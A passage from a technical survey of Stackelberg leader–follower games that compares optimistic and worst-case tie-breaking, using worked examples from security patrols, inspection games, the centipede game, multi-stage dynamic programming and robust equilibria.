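| Target | Attacker, if unprotected | Attacker, if protected | Defender, if unprotected | Defender, if protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The patrol can protect targets 1 and 2 together, target 3 alone, target 4 alone, or targets 2, 3 and 4 together. The optimistic plan uses each of the first three schedules with probability 1/3. This protects every target a third of the time, and the attacker expects 0 from each of them. The defender prefers an attack on target 2, where it loses only 1/3 on average, so H is −1/3.

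The defender can't make target 2 the attacker's only best choice. Using the first schedule less often exposes target 1 as much as target 2, and target 1 is worth twice as much to the attacker. A mixture of other targets also weakly dominates target 2. Attacking target 1 with probability 2/3 and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/6 each does as well as attacking target 2 against any of the first three schedules, and better against the fourth. Near the optimistic plan, the defender can at best make target 1 the only best choice, which loses the defender close to 2/3.

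The defender can secure more with a quite different plan. Splitting the patrol evenly between the first and fourth schedules leaves the attacker indifferent among targets 1, 3 and 4. Putting slightly more weight on the fourth schedule makes target 1 the attacker's only best choice and gives the defender a payoff close to L = −0.5. The optimistic plan yields −0.33 if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, but it secures only −0.67.

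The shortfall can be far larger. In another example, one schedule protects targets 1, 2 and 3 and another protects target 4. The attacker gains 1, 2 and 3 respectively from attacking the first three targets when they are unprotected, and loses the same amounts when they are protected. For the attacker, target 2 is therefore payoff-equivalent to an even mixture of targets 1 and 3. The defender earns 100 for stopping an attack on target 2 and loses nothing by missing one. The optimistic plan uses each schedule half the time and yields 50 if the attacker chooses target 2. Any small change in that split makes the attacker prefer target 1 or target 3, where the defender gets about 0. The best worst-case plan draws the attacker to target 4 and secures about 8.79.

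In a third family of examples, the optimistic plan spreads one patrol over n − 1 schedules and secures 1/(n − 1), while a plan using two schedules secures 1/2. The ratio between these values, (n − 1)/2, grows without bound as n increases.

### The inducible Stackelberg equilibrium

Guo and colleagues propose rating each commitment by its *utility guarantee*, the best worst-case score the defender can approach through arbitrarily small changes to it. Their *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium* consists of the commitment with the highest utility guarantee and the best reply that the defender can induce there. Its value is L.

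Unlike the weak equilibrium, this one always exists, because the value it assigns to a commitment takes into account the values of nearby commitments. In the inspection game, it is an inspection rate of exactly 1/10, with a value of −0.1. A leader who wants the guarantee must still choose a nearby commitment instead, so the equilibrium is best understood as a target to approach.

Guo and colleagues also show that the usual defence of the optimistic rule is sound if every part of a schedule is itself a permitted schedule, so that a patrol may skip any of its stops. If the optimistic plan gives the attacked target some protection, the defender can make the attacker strictly prefer that target by skipping it slightly more often and changing nothing else. A port patrol that can bypass a pier meets the condition, but air marshals who must stay with a sequence of flights do not, nor does a guard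 post that protects everything within a certain radius.

When no two targets are payoff-equivalent, the defender can find the inducible equilibrium by first computing each target's margin with a linear programme and deleting every target whose margin is not positive. The defender then solves the remaining game optimistically, which existing algorithms can do. In tests with up to 400 targets, this procedure took almost the same time as solving the original game optimistically.

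### How often does the gap appear in practice?

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in randomly generated security games. In games with 100 targets and one patrol, only 15 to 30 per cent of the targets were inducible. They then generated 50 games for each of ten settings with 400 to 800 targets and three or five patrols. The optimistic value exceeded what the optimistic plan could secure in 18 to 38 per cent of the games, depending on the setting. In 4 to 14 per cent of the games, another plan could secure more than the optimistic plan. In the remaining overoptimistic games, the defender had the best plan but expected too much from it.

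These rates probably overstate the effect of schedules alone. Guo and colleagues drew every reward as a whole number from 0 to 5 and every penalty as a whole number from −5 to 0. That allows at most 36 combinations of reward and penalty for the attacker, so many targets in a 400-target game must share the same pair, which makes exact ties unavoidable. Schedules turn some of these ties into zero margins.

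If payoffs were drawn from a continuous range, the gap between L and H would almost never appear, even with the same schedules. As in the earlier argument, adding a constant to both of the attacker's payoffs for a target shifts that target's margin by the same constant, and only one constant makes the margin zero. Schedules therefore create a gap only when combined with exact coincidences in the attacker's payoffs. Such coincidences are likely when analysts score targets on a coarse scale or give similar targets the same score.

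Adding small random amounts to the scores would remove the gap in theory but would not improve the defender's plan. If target 2 in the first example were worth 0.001 more to the attacker, whether protected or not, the defender could make it the only best choice, and L would rise to about −1/3. But achieving that value would require the attacker to choose a target based on a difference of at most 0.001.

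## If the two values agree, is the optimistic commitment safe to use?

In almost every finite game, the leader can secure a payoff as close to the optimistic value H as desired, but the commitment with the highest optimistic score can still be unsafe. In the inspection game, where H and L are both −0.1, that commitment is the tie at 1/10. Its worst-case score is −9.6, which is lower than the −6 the leader can guarantee by always inspecting.

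Bulinski and colleagues proved that this problem is typical of optimistic commitments that randomise. They call an optimistic solution *unstable* if the follower has another best reply to the leader's commitment that gives the leader strictly less, and *stable* otherwise. In the inspection game, the optimistic solution is unstable because cheating is also a best reply and gives the inspector 9.5 less.

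### The pure-or-unstable theorems

Bulinski and colleagues have two main theorems, which differ in whose payoffs vary.

- **Theorem 2.5** holds the follower's payoff table fixed, whatever it is, and draws the leader's payoffs from a continuous distribution. With probability one, there is a single optimal commitment under the optimistic rule, and it is either pure (a single action) or mixed and unstable.
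- **Theorem 2.6** draws both players' payoffs at random. With probability one, the single optimal commitment is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

Theorem 2.5 doesn't guarantee that a pure commitment is stable, because the follower's fixed payoff table may contain a tie. In the earlier game with H = 9 and L = 5, the follower gets 9 from either reply to T, and no change in the leader's payoffs removes that tie. If the follower's payoffs are also random, two replies to the same action almost never give the follower exactly the same payoff.

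The argument for Theorem 2.5 has four steps.

1. The follower's payoffs alone determine the best-reply regions, which have a finite number of corners. Because the leader's payoff is linear within each region, some corner is always optimal.
2. Random payoffs almost never give the leader exactly the same amount at two different corners. One corner therefore beats all the others.
3. Suppose that this corner is mixed. The leader can then shift a little probability from one action to another, or shift it the opposite way. If the follower had only one best reply at the corner, that reply would stay best after either small shift, so the corner would lie between two commitments in its own region. No corner can do that, so the follower must have at least two best replies.
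4. The leader's payoffs from these two replies are sums of different random numbers, and they almost never coincide. The optimistic rule has already picked the reply that is best for the leader, so at least one other best reply is strictly worse.

In the inspection game, the corners are the rates 0, 1/10 and 1, whatever the inspector's payoffs are. For 1/10 to be stable, the inspector's payoff there must be the same whether the inspectee complies or cheats. With the other payoffs unchanged, this happens only if the inspector's payoff from inspecting an inspectee who complies is exactly −96 instead of −1. Both replies then give the inspector −9.6, and 1/10 is still optimal. If that payoff is −95 or −97, 1/10 is also optimal, but the inspector's payoffs from the two replies differ by 0.1.

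The theorems leave open how often the optimal commitment is mixed. In one of the paper's examples, each player has two actions, and the follower gets 1 for matching the leader's action and 0 otherwise. The follower is indifferent when the leader plays each action half the time. If the leader's four payoffs are drawn independently and uniformly from the same range, this even mixture is optimal with probability 19/48, or about 40 per cent.

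### How large is the gap?

An unstable commitment might be harmless if the worse reply cost the leader very little. Theorem 2.8 addresses this for leader payoffs drawn independently and uniformly between −W and W. The probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and has a gap of g or less is at most

(leader's actions) × (pairs of follower replies) × (corners) × g/W.

In the matching example, the bound is 2 × 1 × 3 × g/W. With W = 10 and g = 0.1, it is 6 per cent, so the optimal commitment is either pure or has a gap above 0.1 with a probability of at least 94 per cent.

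Only the ratio g/W matters, since drawing payoffs from a wider range enlarges the typical gap in the same way as counting payoffs in cents instead of dollars. The bound weakens quickly as games grow. With ten actions, ten replies and 1,000 corners, it is 450,000 × g/W, which is informative only for gaps smaller than W/450,000. For large games, the theorem therefore shows that a mixed optimum almost always has some gap, but not whether the gap is big enough to matter.

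### A robust value and a robust commitment

These theorems are compatible with von Stengel and Zamir's result that H and L agree in almost every game, because that result is about the leader's value and the theorems are about a particular commitment. If the optimal commitment is mixed, playing it almost never guarantees the leader H, so the leader has to play a nearby one.

The usual defence of the optimistic rule is that a slight change breaks the tie. It is therefore a good defence of H as a forecast, but someone still has to make the change, and standard algorithms don't. Guo and colleagues note that security-game algorithms return a tied solution in most cases because they avoid giving any target more or less protection than it needs.

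Bulinski and colleagues recommend being sceptical of optimistic solutions that require randomisation, and favour choosing commitments by a pessimistic or robust criterion when the leader can't be sure how the follower will break ties. When the reply the leader wants is inducible, following this advice reduces the leader's payoff very little, if at all.

### When a mixed commitment is stable

In a *zero-sum game*, the leader's payoff is the negative of the follower's. Replies that are equally good for the follower are therefore equally bad for the leader, so every commitment is stable, including the mixed ones. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2.5, because each follower table has only one negative, and a randomly drawn leader table matches it with probability zero.

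Analysts don't draw payoffs at random, though, and sometimes choose zero-sum ones. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) describes a system for scheduling ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro, where passengers board without passing a barrier. The sheriff's department is the leader and wants to maximise revenue from tickets and fines. Each rider is a follower who wants to pay as little as possible, so whatever a rider saves, the department loses. Suppose a ticket costs 2 dollars, the fine is 200 dollars, and the chance of inspection is 1 per cent. Then the rider expects to pay 2 dollars, and the department expects to receive 2 dollars, whether or not the rider buys a ticket.

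If the department also disliked fare evasion for its own sake, by the equivalent of 50 cents per evader, this tie would have a gap of 50 cents. In general, if each of the leader's payoffs is within η of the negative of the follower's, the gap at a tie is at most 2η. A nearly zero-sum game can therefore have an unstable optimum, but the instability can't do much harm.

The US Coast Guard's system for patrolling the Port of Boston also began with a zero-sum model. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) report in *PROTECT* that a contracted company of risk analysts scored the port's targets by factors such as economic damage and loss of life. Earlier systems for airports and air marshals had used non-zero-sum models, partly because an attacker might welcome the publicity of a failed attack. Modelling such asymmetries takes more information, so An and colleagues assumed a zero-sum game "for simplicity",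 and the Coast Guard proposed to relax the assumption later. If the symmetric scores misstated the defender's true payoffs by up to 5 points per outcome, two outcomes that tied in the model could really differ by up to 10 points for the defender.

The Boston system also drops the assumption that the attacker always plays a best reply. Its model attacker is more likely to choose better targets but doesn't always choose the best one. Each target therefore has a definite probability of being chosen, so the model needs no tie-breaking rule. The pure-or-unstable theorems don't cover followers of this kind.

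They don't cover certain risk-averse followers either. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* gives two conditions under which a follower facing uncertain payoffs has exactly one best reply to every commitment. The first is that whenever two uncertain payoffs differ by more than a constant, the follower values a blend of them strictly above the average of their separate values. The second is that no two different mixtures of tied actions pay the same in every circumstance. The follower may then hedge by mixing actions, and the mixture changes gradually with the leader's commitment. Because the best reply is always unique, a mixed optimum can be stable.

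### Patrols without zero-sum payoffs

In one class of security games, the optimal plan creates ties even though the payoffs are not drawn at random. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* analyses games like the one at Los Angeles airport, where the defender's patrols are interchangeable and each can protect any single target. Under a mild condition on the attacker's payoffs, the defender has exactly one optimal plan. It gives each attractive target just enough protection to lower the attacker's expected payoff to the same level, and leaves targets worth less than that level unprotected. The attacker is therefore indifferent among the attractive targets.

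The attacker's payoffs alone determine this plan, so it is the same as the plan for a zero-sum version of the game. The plan is stable in the zero-sum version but not always in the original game, because the defender's actual losses can still differ from target to target. It is mixed and stable if all the targets are interchangeable for both players, but unstable if the defender cares which of the tied targets the attacker chooses.

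The four targets from Guo and colleagues' main example show how large the problem is and how much the leader gives up to fix it. Suppose the single patrol can now protect any one target and doesn't have to follow a schedule. The table compares the optimistic plan with a slightly adjusted one.

| Target | Optimistic plan: protection | Attacker expects | Defender expects | Adjusted plan: protection | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
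|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 0.40 | −0.73 | 27.7% | 0.34 | −0.72 |
| 2 | 20.0% | 0.40 | −0.40 | 17.0% | 0.49 | −0.415 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.40 | −1.47 | 27.7% | 0.34 | −1.45 |
| 4 | 26.7% | 0.40 | −1.47 | 27.7% | 0.34 | −1.45 |

Under the optimistic plan, the defender expects −0.40 if the attacker chooses target 2, but −1.47 if the attacker chooses target 3 or 4, which the attacker likes just as much. The adjusted plan moves three percentage points of protection from target 2 to the other targets, which makes target 2 the attacker's only best choice by a margin of 0.15. The defender can then count on −0.415 against an attacker who plays a best reply, which is 0.015 below the optimistic value but avoids a possible drop of more than 1.

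## How is a multi-stage policy scored when the follower may choose any of its best replies?

In a game with several stages, the leader commits to a *policy*, which fixes the leader's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation that can arise. The follower sees the whole policy before play begins and chooses a policy of its own. In principle, the optimistic and worst-case scores apply unchanged. The analyst lists every complete plan the follower could adopt, finds those with the highest payoff for the follower, and scores the leader's policy by the leader's highest payoff among them (optimistic) or the lowest (worst-case).

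The list is usually too long to write down. In Match, a small test game, each player has 2⁷³ deterministic plans for three stages. Planners normally avoid such lists by using *dynamic programming*, which finds the best action in each state at the last stage, then moves back one stage at a time, treating the later choices as settled. In a leader–follower game this can give the wrong answer, because the follower's early actions depend on what the leader has committed to do later.

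### Why working backwards fails

Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues illustrate the problem with the centipede game in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025). In this game, two players take turns, and whoever moves can end the game or let it continue.

| Move | Who moves | Leader's payoff if the game ends here | Follower's payoff if the game ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
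| 1 | Leader | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Follower | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Leader | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Follower | 2 | 4 |

At move 4 the follower does best by ending the game, which gives the leader 2. Working backwards, the leader should end the game at move 3 and get 3. At move 2 the follower would then get only 1 by waiting, so it should end the game and get 2. The leader would get 0 from that, so it should end the game at once, which gives the leader 1 and the follower 0.

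Now suppose the leader commits to continuing at both of its moves. The follower would get 2 by ending the game at move 2 and 4 by ending it at move 4, so it waits until move 4, and the payoffs are (2, 4).

A leader who improves its policy one stage at a time will not find this commitment. If its current policy is to end the game at moves 1 and 3, changing only move 3 seems to lower its payoff there from 3 to 2, and changing only move 1 lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Dibangoye and colleagues use this example to prove that a policy can be suboptimal even when no single-stage change looks better to the leader, and even if the leader uses the follower's long-run payoffs to evaluate each change.

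The leader can do better still by randomising at move 3. If it ends the game there with probability q, a follower who waits at move 2 gets q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q, and the leader gets 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q.

| q | Follower's payoff from ending at move 2 | Follower's payoff from waiting | Leader's optimistic score | Leader's worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
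| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

The leader wants q as high as possible while the follower still waits, so the optimistic plan is again on a tie. H and L are both 8/3, but the leader can only approach L, by choosing q just below 2/3. The leader's commitment for move 3 creates the tie at move 2, so a planner who looked only at move 3 would miss it.

### Keeping every reply until the policy is complete

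Dibangoye and colleagues make dynamic programming work by changing what the planner treats as a state. In their games, both players see the current state of the game and remember their own past actions, but neither sees the other's actions unless the state reveals them. A *decision rule* specifies a player's action at one stage, given what that player remembers, and a policy is a sequence of decision rules. The leader may randomise, but the follower uses only deterministic rules. This restriction does not affect either score, because if the follower mixed best replies, the leader would get an average of what those replies give.

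The planner builds the leader's policy from the first stage onwards:

1. For a given pair of partial policies, the planner computes the *occupancy state*, which is the probability distribution over everything that may have happened so far. It determines each player's expected reward to date.
2. The planner does not know which partial policy the follower will use, so it collects the occupancy states for all of them. This collection is the *credible set*.
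3. When the planner adds a decision rule for the leader, each occupancy state in the set branches into one successor for every decision rule the follower could use at that stage. The old set and the leader's rule together determine the new set.
4. The planner assigns no reward until the leader's policy is complete. It then finds the outcomes with the highest follower return and assigns a *terminal reward*, based on what the leader gets in those outcomes.

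The planner has to wait because a reply that looks poor halfway through can turn out to be the best one. After move 2 of the centipede game, a follower who ended the game has 2 and one who waited has 0, but waiting is better if q is below 2/3.

The leader's problem is now an ordinary single-player planning problem whose states are credible sets. The value of a final set is its terminal reward, and the value of any other set is the highest value among the sets the leader can reach from it with one more decision rule. Garrido-Merchán points out that using occupancy states in a related method for teams requires the planner to know the probabilities with which the game moves between states. The method therefore works for planning but does not by itself allow learning from experience.

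For a given q, the final credible set in the centipede game contains the outcomes (0, 2) and (2 + q, 4 − 3q), and outcomes in which the follower lets the game run past move 4 and does no better. Follower plans that differ only in situations that never arise produce the same occupancy state. The tie between them is harmless, and the credible set does not count them separately.

### The terminal reward sets the tie-breaking rule

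Dibangoye and colleagues describe the credible set as an expression of "epistemic pessimism", meaning that the planner considers all the follower's responses while the policy is incomplete, not that it expects the one that is worst for the leader. Their terminal reward is the *maximum* of the leader's return over the follower-optimal outcomes, so the method computes a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

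A pessimistic leader can use the same credible sets with a different terminal reward:

- optimistic terminal reward = the maximum of the leader's return over the outcomes with the highest follower return
- worst-case terminal reward = the minimum of the leader's return over the same outcomes

Suppose that the leader has two complete policies to choose from:

| Policy | Follower-optimal outcomes (leader, follower) | Optimistic reward | Worst-case reward |
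|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 3) and (2, 3) | 8 | 2 |
| B | (5, 4) | 5 | 5 |

A leader who maximizes the optimistic reward chooses A, and one who maximizes the worst-case reward chooses B. The follower's higher payoff under B does not affect either choice, because the follower compares only replies to the policy the leader has chosen.

If the leader could change A slightly to break the follower's tie in favour of the outcome worth 8, the adjusted policy would beat B under both rules. In the centipede game, an optimistic planner chooses q = 2/3. This policy's worst-case reward is 0, so a pessimistic planner chooses a value such as q = 0.66 and secures 2.66.

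Dynamic programming over credible sets still works with the worst-case reward, because the leader alone chooses the decision rules and each choice leads to a single new set. But the planner must replace the maximum over decision rules with a supremum, because there may be no best rule. A planner who chooses a rule within ε/ℓ of the supremum at each of ℓ stages gets a policy whose worst-case score is within ε of L.

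### What the benchmarks measure

Dibangoye and colleagues tested two versions of their method on five games. In the first, the leader's actions can depend on everything the leader remembers. In the second, the leader's policy is *Markov*, meaning that its actions depend only on the current state and stage. They compared both versions with backward induction and with a method that assumes a *myopic* follower, which considers only its immediate reward. The table shows the leader's optimistic value for each method.

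| Game | Stages | Leader with memory | Markov leader | Backward induction | Myopic follower assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Centipede | 6 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Match | 3 | 0 | −1000 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Match | 6 | 0 | −2000 | −2000 | −2000 |
| Dec-Tiger | 6 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Broadcast channel | 6 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| Patrolling | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

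In Match, the follower can gain slightly by making the leader lose 1,000. Unlike a Markov leader, a leader with memory can deter this by making its later actions depend on what has happened.

The methods all agree in the last three games, where the players' interests coincide or are directly opposed. These games also cannot be used to compare the tie-breaking rules, because any two replies that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader.

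Two older methods that list complete plans and solve linear or integer programmes exceeded the ten-minute limit by the third stage in every game. The credible-set method with memory solved the six-stage centipede game in 3.68 seconds but took 208.6 seconds to solve the six-stage broadcast channel game, which backward induction solved in 0.09 seconds.

The centipede values depend on how the follower breaks ties. For four stages, Dibangoye and colleagues report 2.67, which agrees with the 8/3 above. For six stages, suppose that ending the game gives payoffs of (5, 3) at move 5 and (4, 6) at move 6, which continues the earlier pattern. The leader should then end the game at move 5 with probability 2/3, which gives an optimistic score of 4.67, as reported. But at move 4 the follower is indifferent between waiting and ending the game, and if it ends the game, the leader gets only 2.

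The results for the eight-stage centipede game look wrong. The reported value is 7 with memory and 6.67 without, but memory should not help the leader, because the current position already shows what both players have done. The game's payoff pattern gives 6.67, and the leader could get 7 only if the follower accepted 5 when it could have had 6. The approximate algorithm probably introduced the extra third of a point.

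### Which outcomes can the planner discard?

Credible sets grow quickly, so Dibangoye and colleagues discard some of the occupancy states in them. They group occupancy states that assign the same probabilities to the current state of the game. Within each group, they discard an occupancy state if another gives both players at least as much reward so far and one of them strictly more. If several give identical rewards, they keep only one. They prove that this filter leaves the optimistic score unchanged if the leader's policy is Markov.

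The filter does not preserve the worst-case score. Suppose policy A's outcomes, (8, 3) and (2, 3), end in the same state. The filter discards (2, 3) because (8, 3) is better for the leader and just as good for the follower. The leader's worst remaining payoff is 8, so the planner chooses A over B even though it uses the worst-case reward. In general, the filter removes outcomes that are worse for the leader and equally good for the follower, and those are the outcomes a pessimistic leader has to consider.

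A different filter works for the worst-case score. Within each group, the planner finds the outcomes with the highest follower reward so far and keeps only the one with the lowest leader reward. Against a Markov policy, the most the follower can still earn is the same from every outcome in the group, so an outcome with less follower reward so far can't become part of a best reply. If two outcomes tie on follower reward, then of the follower's best continuations, the one worst for the leader adds the same amount to the leader's reward in both. The outcome with the lower leader reward therefore stays worse for the leader, and the planner can discard the other.

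For example, suppose that one group contains (9, 2), (8, 3), (2, 3) and (1, 1):

| Filter | Outcomes kept |
|---|---|
| Dibangoye and colleagues' filter | (9, 2) and (8, 3) |
| Worst-case filter | (2, 3) |
| Optimistic filter based on the same argument | (8, 3) |

The worst-case filter keeps only one outcome per group, so it also saves more computation than the published filter. By the same argument, an optimistic planner could discard (9, 2), because a follower with 2 can't overtake a follower with 3.

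These filters can fail if the leader has memory. Suppose two histories lead to the same state. In one, the follower gained 1 by harming the leader. In the other, the follower cooperated and gained nothing. A leader who remembers the harm may have committed to a punishment that lowers the follower's payoff by 5. Cooperating is then the better reply, but a filter based only on the current state would already have discarded it. With such a leader, the planner can safely compare two outcomes only if the leader's memory and the follower's knowledge of that memory are also the same in both.

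### Why similar credible sets can have very different values

There are too many credible sets to evaluate them all, so the algorithm evaluates a sample and uses the nearest sampled set to estimate the value of any other. Dibangoye and colleagues justify this with Theorem 4.3, which states that the leader's optimal value is *uniformly continuous*, meaning that sufficiently similar credible sets always have similar values. They measure similarity by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other.

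The centipede game is a counterexample to the theorem at ties, even under the optimistic rule. After move 3 the leader has no decisions left, so the value of the credible set is the policy's optimistic score. At q = 2/3 that score is 2.67. At q = 0.668 the follower gets only 1.996 by waiting, so it ends the game at move 2 and the leader gets 0. The two credible sets are less than 0.003 apart, but their values differ by 2.67.

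The error is in Lemma D.9. The preceding lemma correctly shows that the follower's highest return is nearly the same in two similar sets. Lemma D.9 then assumes that the outcomes which give the follower this return are also similar. They may not be when two replies tie for best, because a tiny change in the leader's policy can make one of them inferior.

The dynamic programming recursion still holds because it does not depend on continuity. Dibangoye and colleagues also bound the algorithm's error in proportion to the distance between sampled sets, but this bound is unproven near ties. A planner who evaluated q = 2/3 and used its value for q = 0.668 would expect 2.67 from a policy that yields nothing.

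Estimates are safer when the follower has a clear preference. If the planner knows each of the follower's returns to within η, and the follower's best outcome has an estimated return more than 2η above that of every outcome that is worse for the leader, then none of those worse outcomes can be a best reply. The same check is useful when a planner cuts an infinite game to a finite number of stages, because this slightly changes the follower's returns and can create or remove a tie.

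### Followers who do not look ahead

Working backwards gives the right answer if the follower is myopic. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) study multi-stage games with one leader and several followers who maximise only their immediate reward. The journal version (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calls such followers "myopically rational". The leader's later plans don't affect what these followers do now. In the centipede game, a myopic follower would end the game at move 2 whatever the leader had promised, so the leader should take its payoff of 1 at the start. But a leader who wrongly assumes the follower is myopic can lose a great deal, as the six-stage benchmark shows.

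In Appendix F, Zhong and colleagues define the pessimistic reply as the followers' best-response policy that gives the leader the lowest value from every state and at every step. A single policy can do this because a myopic follower's best replies in one state do not depend on its choices in any other, so one policy can combine the best replies that are worst for the leader in each state.

The state-by-state definition also works for a single follower who looks ahead, if the leader's policy is Markov and the follower's policy is a best reply from every state, including those never reached in play. The score from the starting state then equals the minimum over complete replies, because behaviour in unreached states does not affect the leader's payoff.

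For myopic followers, the worst-case value of a state x at step h is

Each mixed action available to the leader in state x is scored by the leader's reward now plus the expected value of V_{h+1} at the next state, assuming the followers choose whichever of their best replies makes this sum smallest. The value of state x at stage h, V_h(x), is the supremum of these scores over the leader's mixed actions.

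The second term can determine which reply is worst. An indifferent follower may choose a reply that does the leader no immediate harm but leads to a bad state for the leader. Zhong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that only the leader's action affects the next state. The worst reply is then the one that gives the leader the lowest immediate reward, so errors in future values learned from data can't cause the leader to misidentify it.

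Formula (F.2) in the 2021 version, which defines the pessimistic equilibrium, seems to contain a misprint. It requires the leader's chosen policy, scored with the *optimistic* reply, to do at least as well as every alternative scored with the pessimistic reply. Policies A and B would both pass this test, because their optimistic scores are 8 and 5 and neither has a worst-case score above 5. The algorithm and the max-min problem printed below the formula both use the pessimistic reply throughout, so they select only B.

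Even with this correction, an equilibrium may not exist, because the inspection game, which has none, is a special case with one follower, one state and one step. The algorithm requires a pessimistic equilibrium of a one-shot game at every state. Where none exists, it would have to use an ε-optimal commitment instead.

### When the leader does not know the follower's payoffs

Chang and White (2019), in *Worst-Case Analysis for a Leader-follower Partially Observable Stochastic Game*, consider a leader who knows even less, receiving only noisy observations of the follower's state and not knowing the follower's payoffs, information or degree of rationality. In one example, the leader manages a liquid egg plant and guards against an adversary with a biological toxin.

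Their "worst case" covers every action the follower could take, not just its best replies, so the leader's plan is a maximin strategy. The follower's payoffs play no role, so the planner doesn't have to track a set of best replies and can work backwards. At each stage, the leader picks an action and assumes the follower will respond with whatever minimises the leader's current reward plus its expected future value. The planner needs only the leader's state and *belief*, meaning the probabilities the leader assigns to the follower's possible states.

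In the centipede game, a maximin leader ends the game at once and gets 1, because a follower with unknown payoffs might end it at move 2. If the leader knows the follower's payoffs and can rely on the follower to play a best reply, it can secure almost 2.67.

Chang and White call their value a baseline for the leader's performance, but it does not hold against every follower. The imagined follower in their model acts on the leader's information, whereas a real follower knows its own state. A numerical example from their paper shows the difference. The table gives the leader's rewards from one of its two actions.

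| | Follower in state 1 | Follower in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's first action | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Follower's second action | 8.2 | 1 |

If the leader assigns state 1 a probability of 0.647, both follower actions give the leader 5.66 on average. The leader's other action is worse, so the model's value is 5.66. But a follower who knows its state can use the first action in state 1 and the second in state 2, so the leader is actually guaranteed only 0.647 × 4.6 + 0.353 × 1 = 3.33.

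Chang and White themselves use this example to show that the leader's value is not a convex function of its belief. Standard algorithms for planning with partial information rely on convexity, so Chang and White compute a lower bound on the value instead. Without convexity, information can also appear to hurt the leader. If the leader learned the follower's state before acting, the model's value would fall from 5.66 to 4.25, even though the real guarantee would rise from 3.33 to 4.25.

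### Letting a procedure choose the reply

*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) assumes a *follower-response oracle* instead of a best-reply set. This oracle is a procedure that takes the leader's policy and returns a follower policy, possibly at random. The leader looks for the policy with the highest expected return against the oracle. The oracle can be a learning algorithm that runs for a fixed number of steps, and the policy it returns need not be a best reply.

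As in the credible-set method, the leader earns nothing until the reply is settled. Each episode begins with a response phase, in which the procedure queries the leader's policy to learn what the leader would do in various situations. The follower's policy is then fixed, and the leader plays the game against it for reward. The leader must treat the same game history in the same way in both phases, or it could show the follower one policy and play another. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that, under this condition, each policy earns the same expected return in the constructed problem as it would if the leader committed to it against the oracle.

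The leader's problem contains no explicit tie-breaking rule because the oracle has already applied one. In the simplest example, the follower tries a list of candidate policies in order and keeps the one that earns it the most, or the earliest of these if several tie. Suppose the leader plays policy A from the earlier example and the follower measures its rewards exactly. A scores 8 and beats B if the reply that gives the leader 8 comes first on the list, but scores 2 and loses to B if the other reply comes first. The leader's optimal policy therefore depends on the order of the list, which is unrelated to the follower's preferences. With noisy measurements, the follower might pick each reply half the time, and A would then score 5, the same as B.

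An oracle for a pessimistic leader would also record the leader's return from each trial and break ties between candidates by choosing the one that gives the leader the lowest return. If the trials were noisy, it would need a tolerance for deciding which candidates are tied. The result about equal returns would still hold, but an optimal policy might not exist, as in the centipede game.

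## Does guarding against ties also guard against small mistakes by the follower?

If a commitment leaves the follower with only one best reply, ties can't hurt the leader. The leader is also safe from mistakes that lower the follower's payoff by less than the gap between its best and second-best replies, but not from larger ones. A leader who tries to get as close as possible to the worst-case value L makes this gap small. In the inspection game, the closer the inspector gets to the tie at 1/10, the smaller the mistake that can make the plan fail.

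Suppose the inspectee may overlook any loss below 0.5. A rate of 0.11, which is enough to break the tie, can then still leave the inspector with −9.56. At 0.15, cheating lowers the inspectee's payoff by 0.5, which is too much to overlook, so the inspector gets −0.15. The higher rate lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.04 if the inspectee doesn't cheat, but it removes the risk of losing more than 9.

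Bulinski and colleagues give the same warning about unstable commitments in general. A leader who moves only slightly away from the tie can still do badly if the follower accepts a slightly lower payoff, perhaps by accident.

### The robust Stackelberg equilibrium

In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) make protection against such mistakes part of the leader's goal. Like Loridan and Morgan, they score each commitment by the leader's worst payoff across all replies that leave the follower less than δ below its best payoff, but they keep δ fixed instead of letting it shrink to zero. We call this the commitment's *robust score*.

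A *robust Stackelberg equilibrium*, or δ-RSE, pairs a commitment that has the highest robust score, R(δ), with the near-best reply to it that is worst for the leader. In the inspection game with δ = 0.5, the robust commitment is 0.15 and R(δ) is −0.15.

The definition doesn't depend on why the follower falls short of a best reply. The follower may misjudge its own payoffs, misread the leader's probabilities, or fail to work out which reply is best. The δ-RSE requires only a limit on how much payoff the follower can lose through a mistake, whereas a model that gives every mistake a probability, like the one behind the Boston port patrols, requires evidence about how followers err.

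A δ-RSE exists in every finite game, although finding one can be computationally hard. As in Loridan and Morgan's method, existence depends on counting only replies that cost the follower *less than* δ. Gan and colleagues show this with a game in which the leader chooses a, b or c, and δ is below 1:

| | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, −δ | 1, 0 |
| c | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

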